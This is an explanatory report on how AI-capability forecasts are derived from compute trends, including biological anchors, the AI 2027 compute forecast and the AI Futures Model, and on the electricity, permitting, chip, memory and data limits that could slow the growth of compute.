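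Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. Epoch AI thinks it may help explain how DeepSeek came close to o1 so quickly, but doesn't fully explain it. A steady lag of several months could mean that developers are copying, since they would stay about as far behind as copying takes, or that their own algorithmic progress is as fast as the leaders'. If a developer with few chips took the lead, that would be much harder to explain by copying, but every model that has set a record on the ECI since 2023 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

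Anthropic's small training runs in 2026 are better evidence that the frontier can advance without ever larger runs. The company could not have got ahead just by copying weaker competitors, though it may have used its own larger models to train smaller ones. But it had more than a million H100-equivalents for experiments and serving customers, so its success doesn't show that a company could build a leading model without much compute.

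## How are compute trends turned into dates?

In most forecasts that use compute, the forecaster estimates how much effective compute a capability needs and how fast effective compute is growing, then calculates when there will be enough. Analysts can measure the growth at least roughly, but they can only estimate the requirement until someone has built the system, and their estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

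### The basic calculation

If the largest training run today has effective compute *E*, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year, then a capability that needs *R* arrives after *t* years, where

*t* = log(*R*/*E*) ÷ log *g*

A projection can start from Grok 4's training compute, 5×10^26 FLOP in July 2025. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods give a further threefold gain each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A capability that needs 10^30 FLOP with 2025 methods requires 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4. At that growth rate, it would arrive in about 2.8 years (log 2,000 ÷ log 15), in spring 2028.

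| Effective compute needed (FLOP, 2025 methods) | Date at 15-fold growth a year | Date at threefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | Summer 2026 | Spring 2028 |
| 10^30 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2032 |
| 10^33 | Late 2030 | Autumn 2038 |
| 10^36 | Mid-2033 | Early 2045 |

At 15-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by about two and a half years. If training runs stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, growth would fall to threefold a year, and the same error would move the date by more than six years. Fast growth therefore means that forecasters whose estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of a thousand can still agree on the decade.

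Errors in the growth rate matter less when the date is close. If training compute grows fourfold, which fits recent runs better, the date for 10^30 FLOP moves from spring to summer 2028. If algorithmic progress is tenfold, which is Anson Ho's current guess, the date moves to mid-2027.

The calculation also assumes that a single number determines what a model can do. Reinforcement learning and longer answers have made this assumption harder to defend. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group that relies on effective compute more than most, wrote in August 2026 that the idea of training compute as such a number "seems increasingly fraught".

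### Biological anchors

The most detailed attempt to estimate the requirement is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence, so she looked for biological quantities that might indicate how much computation it takes to produce such intelligence. She started from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP/s, although the true figure could be far higher or lower.

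She used six of these quantities, or anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Basis for the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Training a roughly brain-sized network on tasks with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
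| Long-horizon network | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since neurons first evolved | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that even the highest of these would not be enough. Growing up takes about a billion seconds, so the lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP, while the evolution anchor is about 10^41 FLOP. The three network anchors differ by a factor of roughly a thousand, because a model that gets feedback only after an hour of work needs thousands of times as much computation per lesson as one that gets it after a second.

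To get from the anchors to a date, Cotra took four steps:

1. She combined the anchors into a probability distribution over the FLOP needed with 2020 methods.
2. She assumed that better methods would halve this requirement every two to three years, up to a limit.
3. She projected what developers could buy. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, and the budget for the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it was 1% of US GDP.
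4. For each year, she added up the probability of all the requirements that developers could by then afford.

The result was a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the whole approach on the grounds that brains and artificial networks use computation so differently that the amount one needs doesn't constrain the amount the other needs. He also argued that the requirement depends on what designers know. A far smaller training run might be enough if they have a good enough idea, and even a far larger one might fail if they don't. He pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison with the brain in 1988 to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

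Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that he used the anchors mainly to set rough bounds. If developers could eventually afford to repeat a search as wasteful as evolution, it would be hard to argue that transformative AI was centuries away. This is a reasonable use of the evolution anchor, but it doesn't justify the 2052 median, which depends on the weights Cotra gave to the anchors in between. She chose those weights by judgement, with little help from biology.

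Some of Cotra's inputs can be checked six years later. Her budget for 2025 was about right, since Grok 4's training run cost roughly half a billion dollars. Her estimate of algorithmic progress was much too low. She assumed that the compute requirement would halve every two and a half years, which is a fourfold fall in five years. At threefold progress a year, it falls by a factor of more than 200. Her lowest anchor, the 10^24 FLOP of a human upbringing, gave too early a date. GPT-4 took about 20 times that much compute and didn't transform the world, although Cotra had given the anchor little weight and adjusted it upwards.

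In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. One important reason was that her forecast now required less of the AI. She thought a system that could automate AI research would be enough, because it could develop the remaining capabilities. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would produce such a system. Neither change came from new information about brains, which supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the biology contributed little to the forecast.

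### Counting orders of magnitude

In *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated from earlier AI models rather than from the brain. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschool child and GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright secondary-school pupil. He estimated that effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from one to the other. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithmic progress added roughly another half. He expected effective compute to grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5.

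He argued that a second jump of the same size could take models from the level of a school pupil to that of an expert, so it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 they could do the work of an AI researcher. He expected further gains from "unhobbling", his term for letting a model use tools, think for longer and work as an agent.

Aschenbrenner's method replaces an estimate of *R* in FLOP with the assumption that equal steps in the logarithm of compute bring equal steps in ability. School ages are a poor measure of ability here, because GPT-4 knew more than any teenager but failed at things a child can do. The scaling laws don't imply that the step from preschooler to pupil is the same size as the step from pupil to researcher. If the later step takes eight orders of magnitude instead of five, the date moves three years later at his growth rate.

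Aschenbrenner's compute trend has held up well. Growing by half an order of magnitude a year from GPT-4's 2×10^25 FLOP, training compute would reach 1.1×10^27 FLOP by September 2026, which is in the middle of the rough estimates for GPT-6. But much of the improvement in capabilities came from reinforcement learning, which he would have counted mostly as unhobbling.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had also thought that larger training runs might bring sudden progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explains that he had seen a reasonable case that a big increase in reinforcement learning would raise METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. Instead, the horizon's doubling time shortened from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025. By his estimate, several training runs were by then much bigger than GPT-4's, and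 none had produced a very large jump. Progress over several years has roughly kept up with Aschenbrenner's count, but a tenfold increase in the size of a training run only weakly predicts what the next model will be able to do.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading company automates its own research during 2027. Its overall timing was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the scenario's chip figures.

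Dean started with the supply chain. He expected the efficiency of AI chips to improve 1.35-fold a year and production to grow 1.65-fold, so the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. He expected advanced packaging (which joins processors to memory) and fast memory to limit production. He thought manufacturers could double their capacity for both each year, but that newer designs would be harder to make, reducing production growth by a factor of 1.2. He then assumed that the leading company's share of the world's compute would grow 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, or about 40-fold in the three years to December 2027.

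| | Dean's forecast | What later estimates show |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| World's AI compute, end of 2026 | 40 million | Over 50 million sold, if sales keep to their trend |
| Leading company, end of 2025 | About 1.6 million (460,000 a year earlier, times 3.4) | 1.7 million for OpenAI, with a range of 1.3–2.2 million |
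| Leading company's power | 10 GW at the end of 2027 | 1.9 GW for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with 5–6 GW expected a year later |

Dean's forecast has been accurate so far, though slightly low for the world as a whole. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold again in 2027, the total will pass his figure of 100 million before the end of that year. Dean had an advantage over people who forecast capabilities, because the main constraints on chips for the next two or three years were already visible.

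How companies would use the chips was harder to predict. In the scenario, the leading company had trained a model with 10^27 FLOP by late 2025 and was building data centres for a run of 10^28. The largest actual runs reached roughly 10^27 in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that compute growth was mostly on pace with the scenario, with the largest training run as the possible exception. Their best guess was that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5, though they stressed how uncertain this was.

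They concluded that, overall, the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, after more data came in, and gave a range of 70–90% in August. The compute arrived on time, but the scenario as a whole ran late, partly because they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research when the scenario began.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also showed how much a forecast can depend on future compute. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario would reach fully automated coding in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. But they expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years. Accounting for this, but not for any speed-up from AI research, moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

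### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced its earlier calculations with a new model in December 2025. Compute is still an important input, but the model also includes labour and research skill, and lets AI systems contribute to both. Each round works as follows:

1. Coding labour, from people and AI systems, combines with the developer's chips to determine how many experiments it can run.
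2. Research taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and interpreting them, determines how much the developer learns from each one.
3. What it learns improves its methods. Better methods, multiplied by training compute, give effective compute.
4. Higher effective compute produces models that can do more of the coding and have better taste, and these feed into the next round.

In the model, slower growth in chips therefore slows AI progress in two ways, through smaller training runs and fewer experiments. Research taste also matters a great deal. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, assumes that a top researcher gets about four times as much from the same experiments as a median one.

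The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute each milestone requires. Its first major milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Until August 2026, the forecasters set this requirement using METR's time horizons. They chose the time horizon an Automated Coder would need and worked out how much effective compute would have to increase to reach it.

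Choosing that horizon is largely guesswork. By METR's rule of thumb, as Wiblin reports it, a model that completes a set of tasks half the time on average always succeeds at a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third and never succeeds at the rest. So a 50% success rate at month-long tasks doesn't mean that the model could replace an engineer for half of each month. A company would still need engineers for the third of the work that the model can't do. The AI Futures Project isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

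In August the group added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If there is no speed-up, uplift is 1, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at regular intervals:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, or spring 2028. The result depends on figures that nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4 in April 2026. With that value and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from staff surveys, the formula gives nine months, or early 2027.

 

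Staff probably overestimate the level of uplift, as people tend to when judging how much AI helps them. The trend is more reliable unless that bias has grown, but the surveys behind it covered different people. The first, in September 2025, asked 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

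The third method estimates the capability required from revenue. The leading developer's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the forecasters guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and work back to the corresponding score. This doesn't account for other reasons revenue might rise, such as higher profit margins or a larger share of chips being used to serve customers.

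All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge they may have favoured numbers that confirmed their views.

### Why the odds may be highest before about 2030

Compute forecasts often give the next few years a much higher chance of a breakthrough than the years after. Aschenbrenner summarised the argument as "this decade or bust". Training compute has grown so fast partly because companies multiplied their budgets from a very low base. A company that already spends hundreds of billions of dollars can't keep multiplying its budget for long, and chip production and electricity supply are also limited. If growth slows around 2030, training compute will be less likely to reach the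 level needed for a breakthrough in any given year after that.

Suppose that in July 2025 a forecaster thought the requirement was equally likely to lie anywhere in the ten orders of magnitude above Grok 4. Suppose also that effective compute grows 15-fold a year until the end of 2030 and threefold a year afterwards. Each year of fast growth covers 1.18 orders of magnitude and so has a 12% chance of reaching the requirement, while each later year covers 0.48 and has a 5% chance. The forecaster would therefore see a 65% chance of reaching the requirement in the five and a half years to the end of 2030, with the other 35% spread over more than seven years after that.

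The yearly chance of reaching the threshold still drops if the forecaster takes into account that it hasn't been reached so far. If it hadn't been reached by the start of 2030, the chance for the coming year would be 25%. If it still hadn't been reached a year later, the chance would be about 14%.

The argument assumes that the compute requirement lies within the range developers will soon cross. Someone who is confident that it is 10^40 FLOP has no reason to expect much from this decade. The argument also assumes that a lack of effective compute is holding progress back. If progress instead depends on an idea that takes researchers twenty years to find, a slowdown in construction changes the odds less.

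The dates also depend on algorithmic progress continuing at roughly its past rate. If researchers need ever more chips for experiments, algorithmic progress will slow when construction does, and the drop after 2030 will be steeper. It could instead speed up enough to remove the drop if AI systems take over the research.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have the expected shape, with more probability per year on the near term than on later years. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, gave a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which puts 60 percentage points in under three and a half years and 20 in the next five. In an earlier discussion of the model, the AI Futures Project attributed the long tail of late dates partly to slower growth in compute and human labour. But anyone who expects an Automated Coder soon will put less probability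 on later years regardless of compute, so the shape alone doesn't show how much of the decline comes from slower compute growth.

### What moved the latest dates

The forecasters have changed their dates a great deal in the past year:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
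| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The last milestone, which is harder than the first, is the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Since August, the group has assumed in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows development.

None of these changes came mainly from news about data centres. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to faster progress in agentic coding. New models had stayed on the steeper trend in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings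 the date forward by about six months.

Other forecasters were also too cautious about software. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, and by November the best models had a time horizon of about a working week.

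The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

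Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and put the chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028 at 35–65%.

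The forecasters reached the new date in several ways. Simple extrapolations of research taste, uplift and the share of Anthropic's work that AI does gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of the full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when they also required the acceleration to have been only 1.2-fold in May. February 2027 deserves less weight than the simple extrapolations because it comes from the few runs that happened to fit, in a model that had just failed badly, and the forecasters have not settled on why it failed.

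The error also reversed an earlier lesson about overriding a model. For AI 2027, the group's old model forecast a superhuman coder (a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in December 2028. Lifland distrusted the model and chose 2030 instead. In August 2026 he thought his date looked closer to the truth than the model's, but three months later he expected a more advanced system in 2027.

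Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in its study, drew a similar conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The basis for these forecasts has changed considerably since 2020, as her argument starts from the observed speed of research at one company and doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain.

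Much now depends on one report, and outsiders can't check its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included, as Lorica notes. An acceleration of 1.1-fold would be roughly consistent with the old model.

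The economist Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but later thought people were reading too much into them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the report concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect slower progress already accept that AI research could be automated soon. They doubt that AI would then surpass experts in other fields, because that expertise may require data that a developer can't generate inside its own data centres. METR's evidence doesn't bear on that question, so it supports the 2027 date for an automated AI researcher much better than the 35–65% chance of AI that surpasses experts at almost everything.

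Tadepalli also thinks compute for experiments, as distinct from final training runs, is a likely cause of the acceleration. If he is right, the faster pace depends on companies continuing to add chips, and a slowdown in construction would push the new dates back.

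## What could slow the growth of compute?

AI compute will probably keep growing at close to its recent pace through 2027, because most of the American data centres due that year are already under construction. A shortage of electricity or permits could slow growth in 2028. After that, the main obstacle is money, since companies already spend about a trillion dollars a year and can't keep doubling that for long.

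### Two earlier predictions of a limit

In 2018, OpenAI researchers found that the compute used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Four years later, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, calculated that if this growth continued and the price of compute stayed the same, training one model would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. Chips would run out sooner, because by the end of 2025 training a single model would require every GPU in every data centre for three years.

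CSET overestimated the supply of chips. It assumed that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year, but Nvidia, by far the largest supplier, shipped only 3.8 million in 2023. Since compute grew more than elevenfold a year under the trend, even a tenfold error moves the date when chip supply would limit the trend by only about a year.

CSET correctly concluded that the trend would soon break, and that growth would probably slow rather than stop. At the old pace, the largest training run would have reached about 10^30 FLOP by September 2026, roughly a thousand times the estimates for GPT-6. Yet compute still grew four- or fivefold a year, and developers kept relying on it more than CSET expected. CSET also thought the difficulty of splitting a model across many chips was arguably the main obstacle. One of the largest models it described used 4,480 GPUs in 2021, whereas Colossus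 1 had 100,000 three years later.

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the world could physically support by 2030 if a developer were willing to pay for it. Its answer was about 2×10^29 FLOP, which is where fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would lead. It considered four limits:

| Limit | Epoch AI's estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 |
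| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 |
| Chips available for training | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5×10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 |
| Communication delay | Time for chips to exchange results | 3×10^30 to 10^32 |

The forecast still looks reasonable. If the largest run was about 10^27 FLOP in September 2026 and runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will reach 2×10^29 FLOP in mid-2030. A six-month run of that size, with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, needs about 16 million H100-equivalents. Companies will probably have bought three times as many by the end of 2026. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, the chips for the run would draw about 3.6 gigawatts of IT power in 2030, or 4 to 5 gigawatts with cooling, compared with the 6 gigawatts Epoch AI had expected. The world can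 supply enough chips and power for such a run, but one developer would have to secure them and use them for a single model.

Communication delay, which restricts how many training steps fit into a run, is the furthest of the four limits from being reached. Epoch AI imagined data centres across the United States connected by an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre, where exchanging results would add at least 0.11 seconds to each step. A 300-day run could still include 240 million steps. At 60 million tokens per step, that allows about 6×10^31 FLOP, 300 times the compute of the run that Epoch AI thought feasible.

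### Electricity

Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first. Its central estimate in 2024 was that US data centres of all kinds would grow from 40 gigawatts to about 90 by 2030. Forecasts have since risen sharply. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, SemiAnalysis, 2026) forecasts that the United States will add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028 alone.

That looks optimistic, because most of this capacity has not started construction and would need a lot of new power generation. Epoch AI's precedent for a rapid expansion of the power supply is 2000 to 2010, when the United States added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity a year.

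Connecting to the grid is slow. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study, a new transmission line takes about ten years, new power plants wait an average of five years for a connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. In Texas, companies have asked to connect projects that would draw 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state grid's record demand (E&E News, *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*). About 90% of that is for data centres (the law firm Foley, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). Experts expect far less new demand than that soon, so the queue is a poor forecast of construction, but it does show why developers look for ways around the grid.

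The usual way is to build a gas plant on the site, which adds little to the cost. Epoch AI put the construction cost of a gas plant without carbon capture at about $900 per kilowatt, or $0.9 billion per gigawatt, which is 2–3% of the price of a one-gigawatt data centre. Developers could therefore pay several times as much for turbines and still go ahead.

Gas turbines are scarce. Power 107's *Surge in gas-fired power for data centers, with Texas leading* reports that GE Vernova, a major manufacturer, had an 83-gigawatt backlog in its gas power business in January, and that Mitsubishi had already sold most of its production for 2027 and 2028. Developers in Texas alone are working on 80.6 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, not all of it for data centres. About 58 gigawatts of the total has all its permits or is under construction.

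Some of these private power plants are as large as the biggest public ones. Pacifico Energy has air permits for GW Ranch, a site in West Texas that would have 7.65 gigawatts of its own gas, solar and battery capacity. It plans to deliver the first power in the first half of 2027, according to Energy Central's *Texas approves ‘largest permitted data center campus’ in the U.S*. Such plants avoid the wait for a grid connection but still need permits, which became less certain in 2026.

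### Permits and elections

Texas changed its rules three times between August and November 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a grid connection, and paused approvals until the audit was complete. TechSpot pointed out that projects with their own power were exempt. On 21 September, Abbott closed that gap by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data-centre projects.

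Abbott lost the election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa on 3 November. Ten days later, his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information on local impacts. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, and *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (Gilmer Mirror, 2026), a reprint from the Texas Tribune, confirms this. One of the first approvals was for a 750-megawatt gas plant at a planned SpaceX data centre.

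New permits may stop again soon, because Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027, has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. Most laws passed in the spring would not take effect until September. Since the election, Hinojosa has reassured businesses that she doesn't hate data centres, so the length of any moratorium is hard to predict.

Opposition to data centres extends well beyond Texas. New York introduced the first statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres in July. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and in 40 of them they favoured restrictions or opposed development, according to Mesa. Residents' most common complaint was rising electricity bills.

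Gioino (2026) argues in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* that voters wanted limits and payment rather than a halt. Grove City, Ohio, for example, now requires a public vote on any project above 20 megawatts. Sunbury, another Ohio town, banned data centres above 25 megawatts after Amazon proposed a $2 billion campus there. But limits this low rule out the sites that matter most for frontier AI, the largest of which are 25 to 50 times Sunbury's limit.

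The elections will have little effect on capacity due in 2027, because about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts that Barkin and colleagues count in the 20 leading states is already under construction. The risk is to capacity planned for 2028. Democrats won governorships from Republicans in states with 37% of planned US capacity (Jassem, 2026, *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure*). The credit insurer Allianz Trade estimates that about 30 gigawatts planned for 2028 are in states where candidates had called for a pause (高, 2026, *白宫欲推“本土化”，地方选举却亮红灯*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

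If all 30 gigawatts slipped by a year, the United States would add about 32 gigawatts in 2028 instead of 62. That is close to the 2027 figure, so even this fairly extreme case would keep annual additions roughly flat for a year. Allianz Trade expects a smaller effect, with some of the 2028 capacity opening later or in friendlier states and developers paying more for power and grid upgrades. It warns that stricter moratoriums in Texas and New York could reduce the amount of construction as well as raise its cost.

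Building data centres abroad instead would be difficult. On 20 November, President Trump threatened to impose heavy taxes on companies that do so, although he has issued no order. Other countries also have limited room for more data centres. Malaysia, one of the fastest-growing markets, has about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity operating and another five under construction or planned, and data centres already take about 70% of the country's new generating capacity.

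The elections may also have affected OpenAI's plans. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported on 6 November that the company was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027 capacity. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in a television interview the same day that the expansion would go ahead, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). Friar's statement is on the record and is stronger evidence, but it doesn't rule out a lower target for 2027.

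OpenAI has also offered to pay for local acceptance. Two days after the vote, it promised to cover the electricity and grid costs of the campuses it owns and operates, and to provide financial guarantees in case a project falls through (ABC News, *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections*, 2026). Power is a small part of a data centre's cost, so OpenAI can afford this more easily than a delay.

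### Chips and memory

In 2024, fast memory and the packaging step that joins it to processors limited chip production, while the silicon wafers used to make processors were plentiful. Epoch AI calculated that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, would need only about 5% of its capacity on the relevant production lines to make two million H100s, roughly the number Nvidia was expected to ship that year.

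Epoch AI expected chip production to grow by 30–100% a year until 2030. So far, growth has been near the top of that range. The total computing power of chips sold has grown 2.5-fold a year. If each chip improves 1.35-fold a year, as Dean assumed in the AI 2027 compute forecast, the number of chips has grown by about 85% a year.

This growth has drawn on spare capacity that will eventually run out. As AI takes a larger share of the most advanced wafers, chip companies first have to outbid phone makers for them, and later TSMC has to build new factories. Similarly, memory makers increased the supply of fast memory in 2024 largely by switching production from ordinary memory, which may help explain the sharp rise in memory prices in 2026.

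Analysts disagree about which shortage comes first. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips, and Cedric Chehab, chief economist of the research firm BMI, still calls power the main limit on data centres worldwide. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit chip production. The price rises suggest that memory is the tightest limit in 2026. Power looks more likely to be the tightest in 2028, because upgrading a chip factory takes about two years and building a transmission line takes much longer.

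### Training text

A shortage of text could also limit training, though developers could still add chips. In 2024, the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion, excluding duplicates, with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. Using all 500 trillion at the usual ratio of text to model size would allow a training run of about 8×10^28 FLOP. Developers would reach that size around 2029 if training compute grew fourfold each year.

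Text could run short earlier than that. Many recent models are sparse, which means they use only some of their parameters for each token. Sparse models make better use of compute but need more text. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, cites experiments in which the best ratio of tokens to active parameters was about six times higher for a model that uses one parameter in 32 than for an ordinary model. Starting from 40 tokens per parameter, the ratio Meta measured for Llama 3, gives 240. Since training compute is about six times the active parameters *N* times the tokens, a run with compute *C* then needs

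*N* = √(*C* ÷ (6 × 240)) active parameters and 240*N* tokens.

A training run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of GPT-6, would need 200 trillion tokens of data. A run of 5×10^28 FLOP, which Nesov thought possible by 2028, would need about 1,400 trillion. The largest training sets that developers had disclosed by spring 2025 held 36 to 40 trillion.

Developers can reuse text. In one experiment, repeating text up to five times worked almost as well as using the same amount of new text, and up to 15 repetitions still helped somewhat. Five passes through 40 trillion tokens would just cover the 10^27 run, but reaching 1,400 trillion tokens would take 35 passes. A commenter on Nesov's post suspected that repetition would work less well for very large collections, because they already repeat the same ideas many times. Nesov replied that developers could repeat the best text more often than the rest,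 since adding poor text can do more harm than repeating good text.

The shortage of text is a weaker limit than these figures suggest, because developers don't have to use all their compute to pretrain on text. They can generate synthetic training data, train on images and video, or use more compute for reinforcement learning, experiments and inference.

### Longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth would slow well before any of these supplies ran out. They reasoned that investors are unsure whether more compute will pay off, so they won't pay for a thousandfold increase at once. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how much the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next one. Each round takes longer than the last because larger amounts of compute require slower kinds of construction:

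| What a developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory substantially | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

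Lead time rises by about a year for each tenfold increase in compute. Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that its value was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. The extra delays add up from one round to the next and move the date to about 2035. Edelman and Ho acknowledged that the effect might be only half as large, and that companies could shorten lead times, for example by applying for permits before they had the money.

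OpenAI has sped up since then. Its spending on compute, the basis for the 2.2-fold estimate, rose 2.4-fold in 2025 and would triple in 2026 under its plans. Its computing power grew about fourfold in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, it would cost about $460 billion at $38 billion per gigawatt. Another year of 2.2-fold growth would bring the total to a trillion dollars at the end of 2028, nearly two years earlier than even the forecast without delays.

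Part of the gap comes from the starting point, because the 0.6 gigawatts that OpenAI used at the end of 2024 would already have cost about $23 billion at the same price per gigawatt. But investors have also not waited for results so far, contrary to the assumption. By September 2025, OpenAI had announced nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity while using less than 2. Fortune (2026) reports that it had added about 12 more by August 2026.

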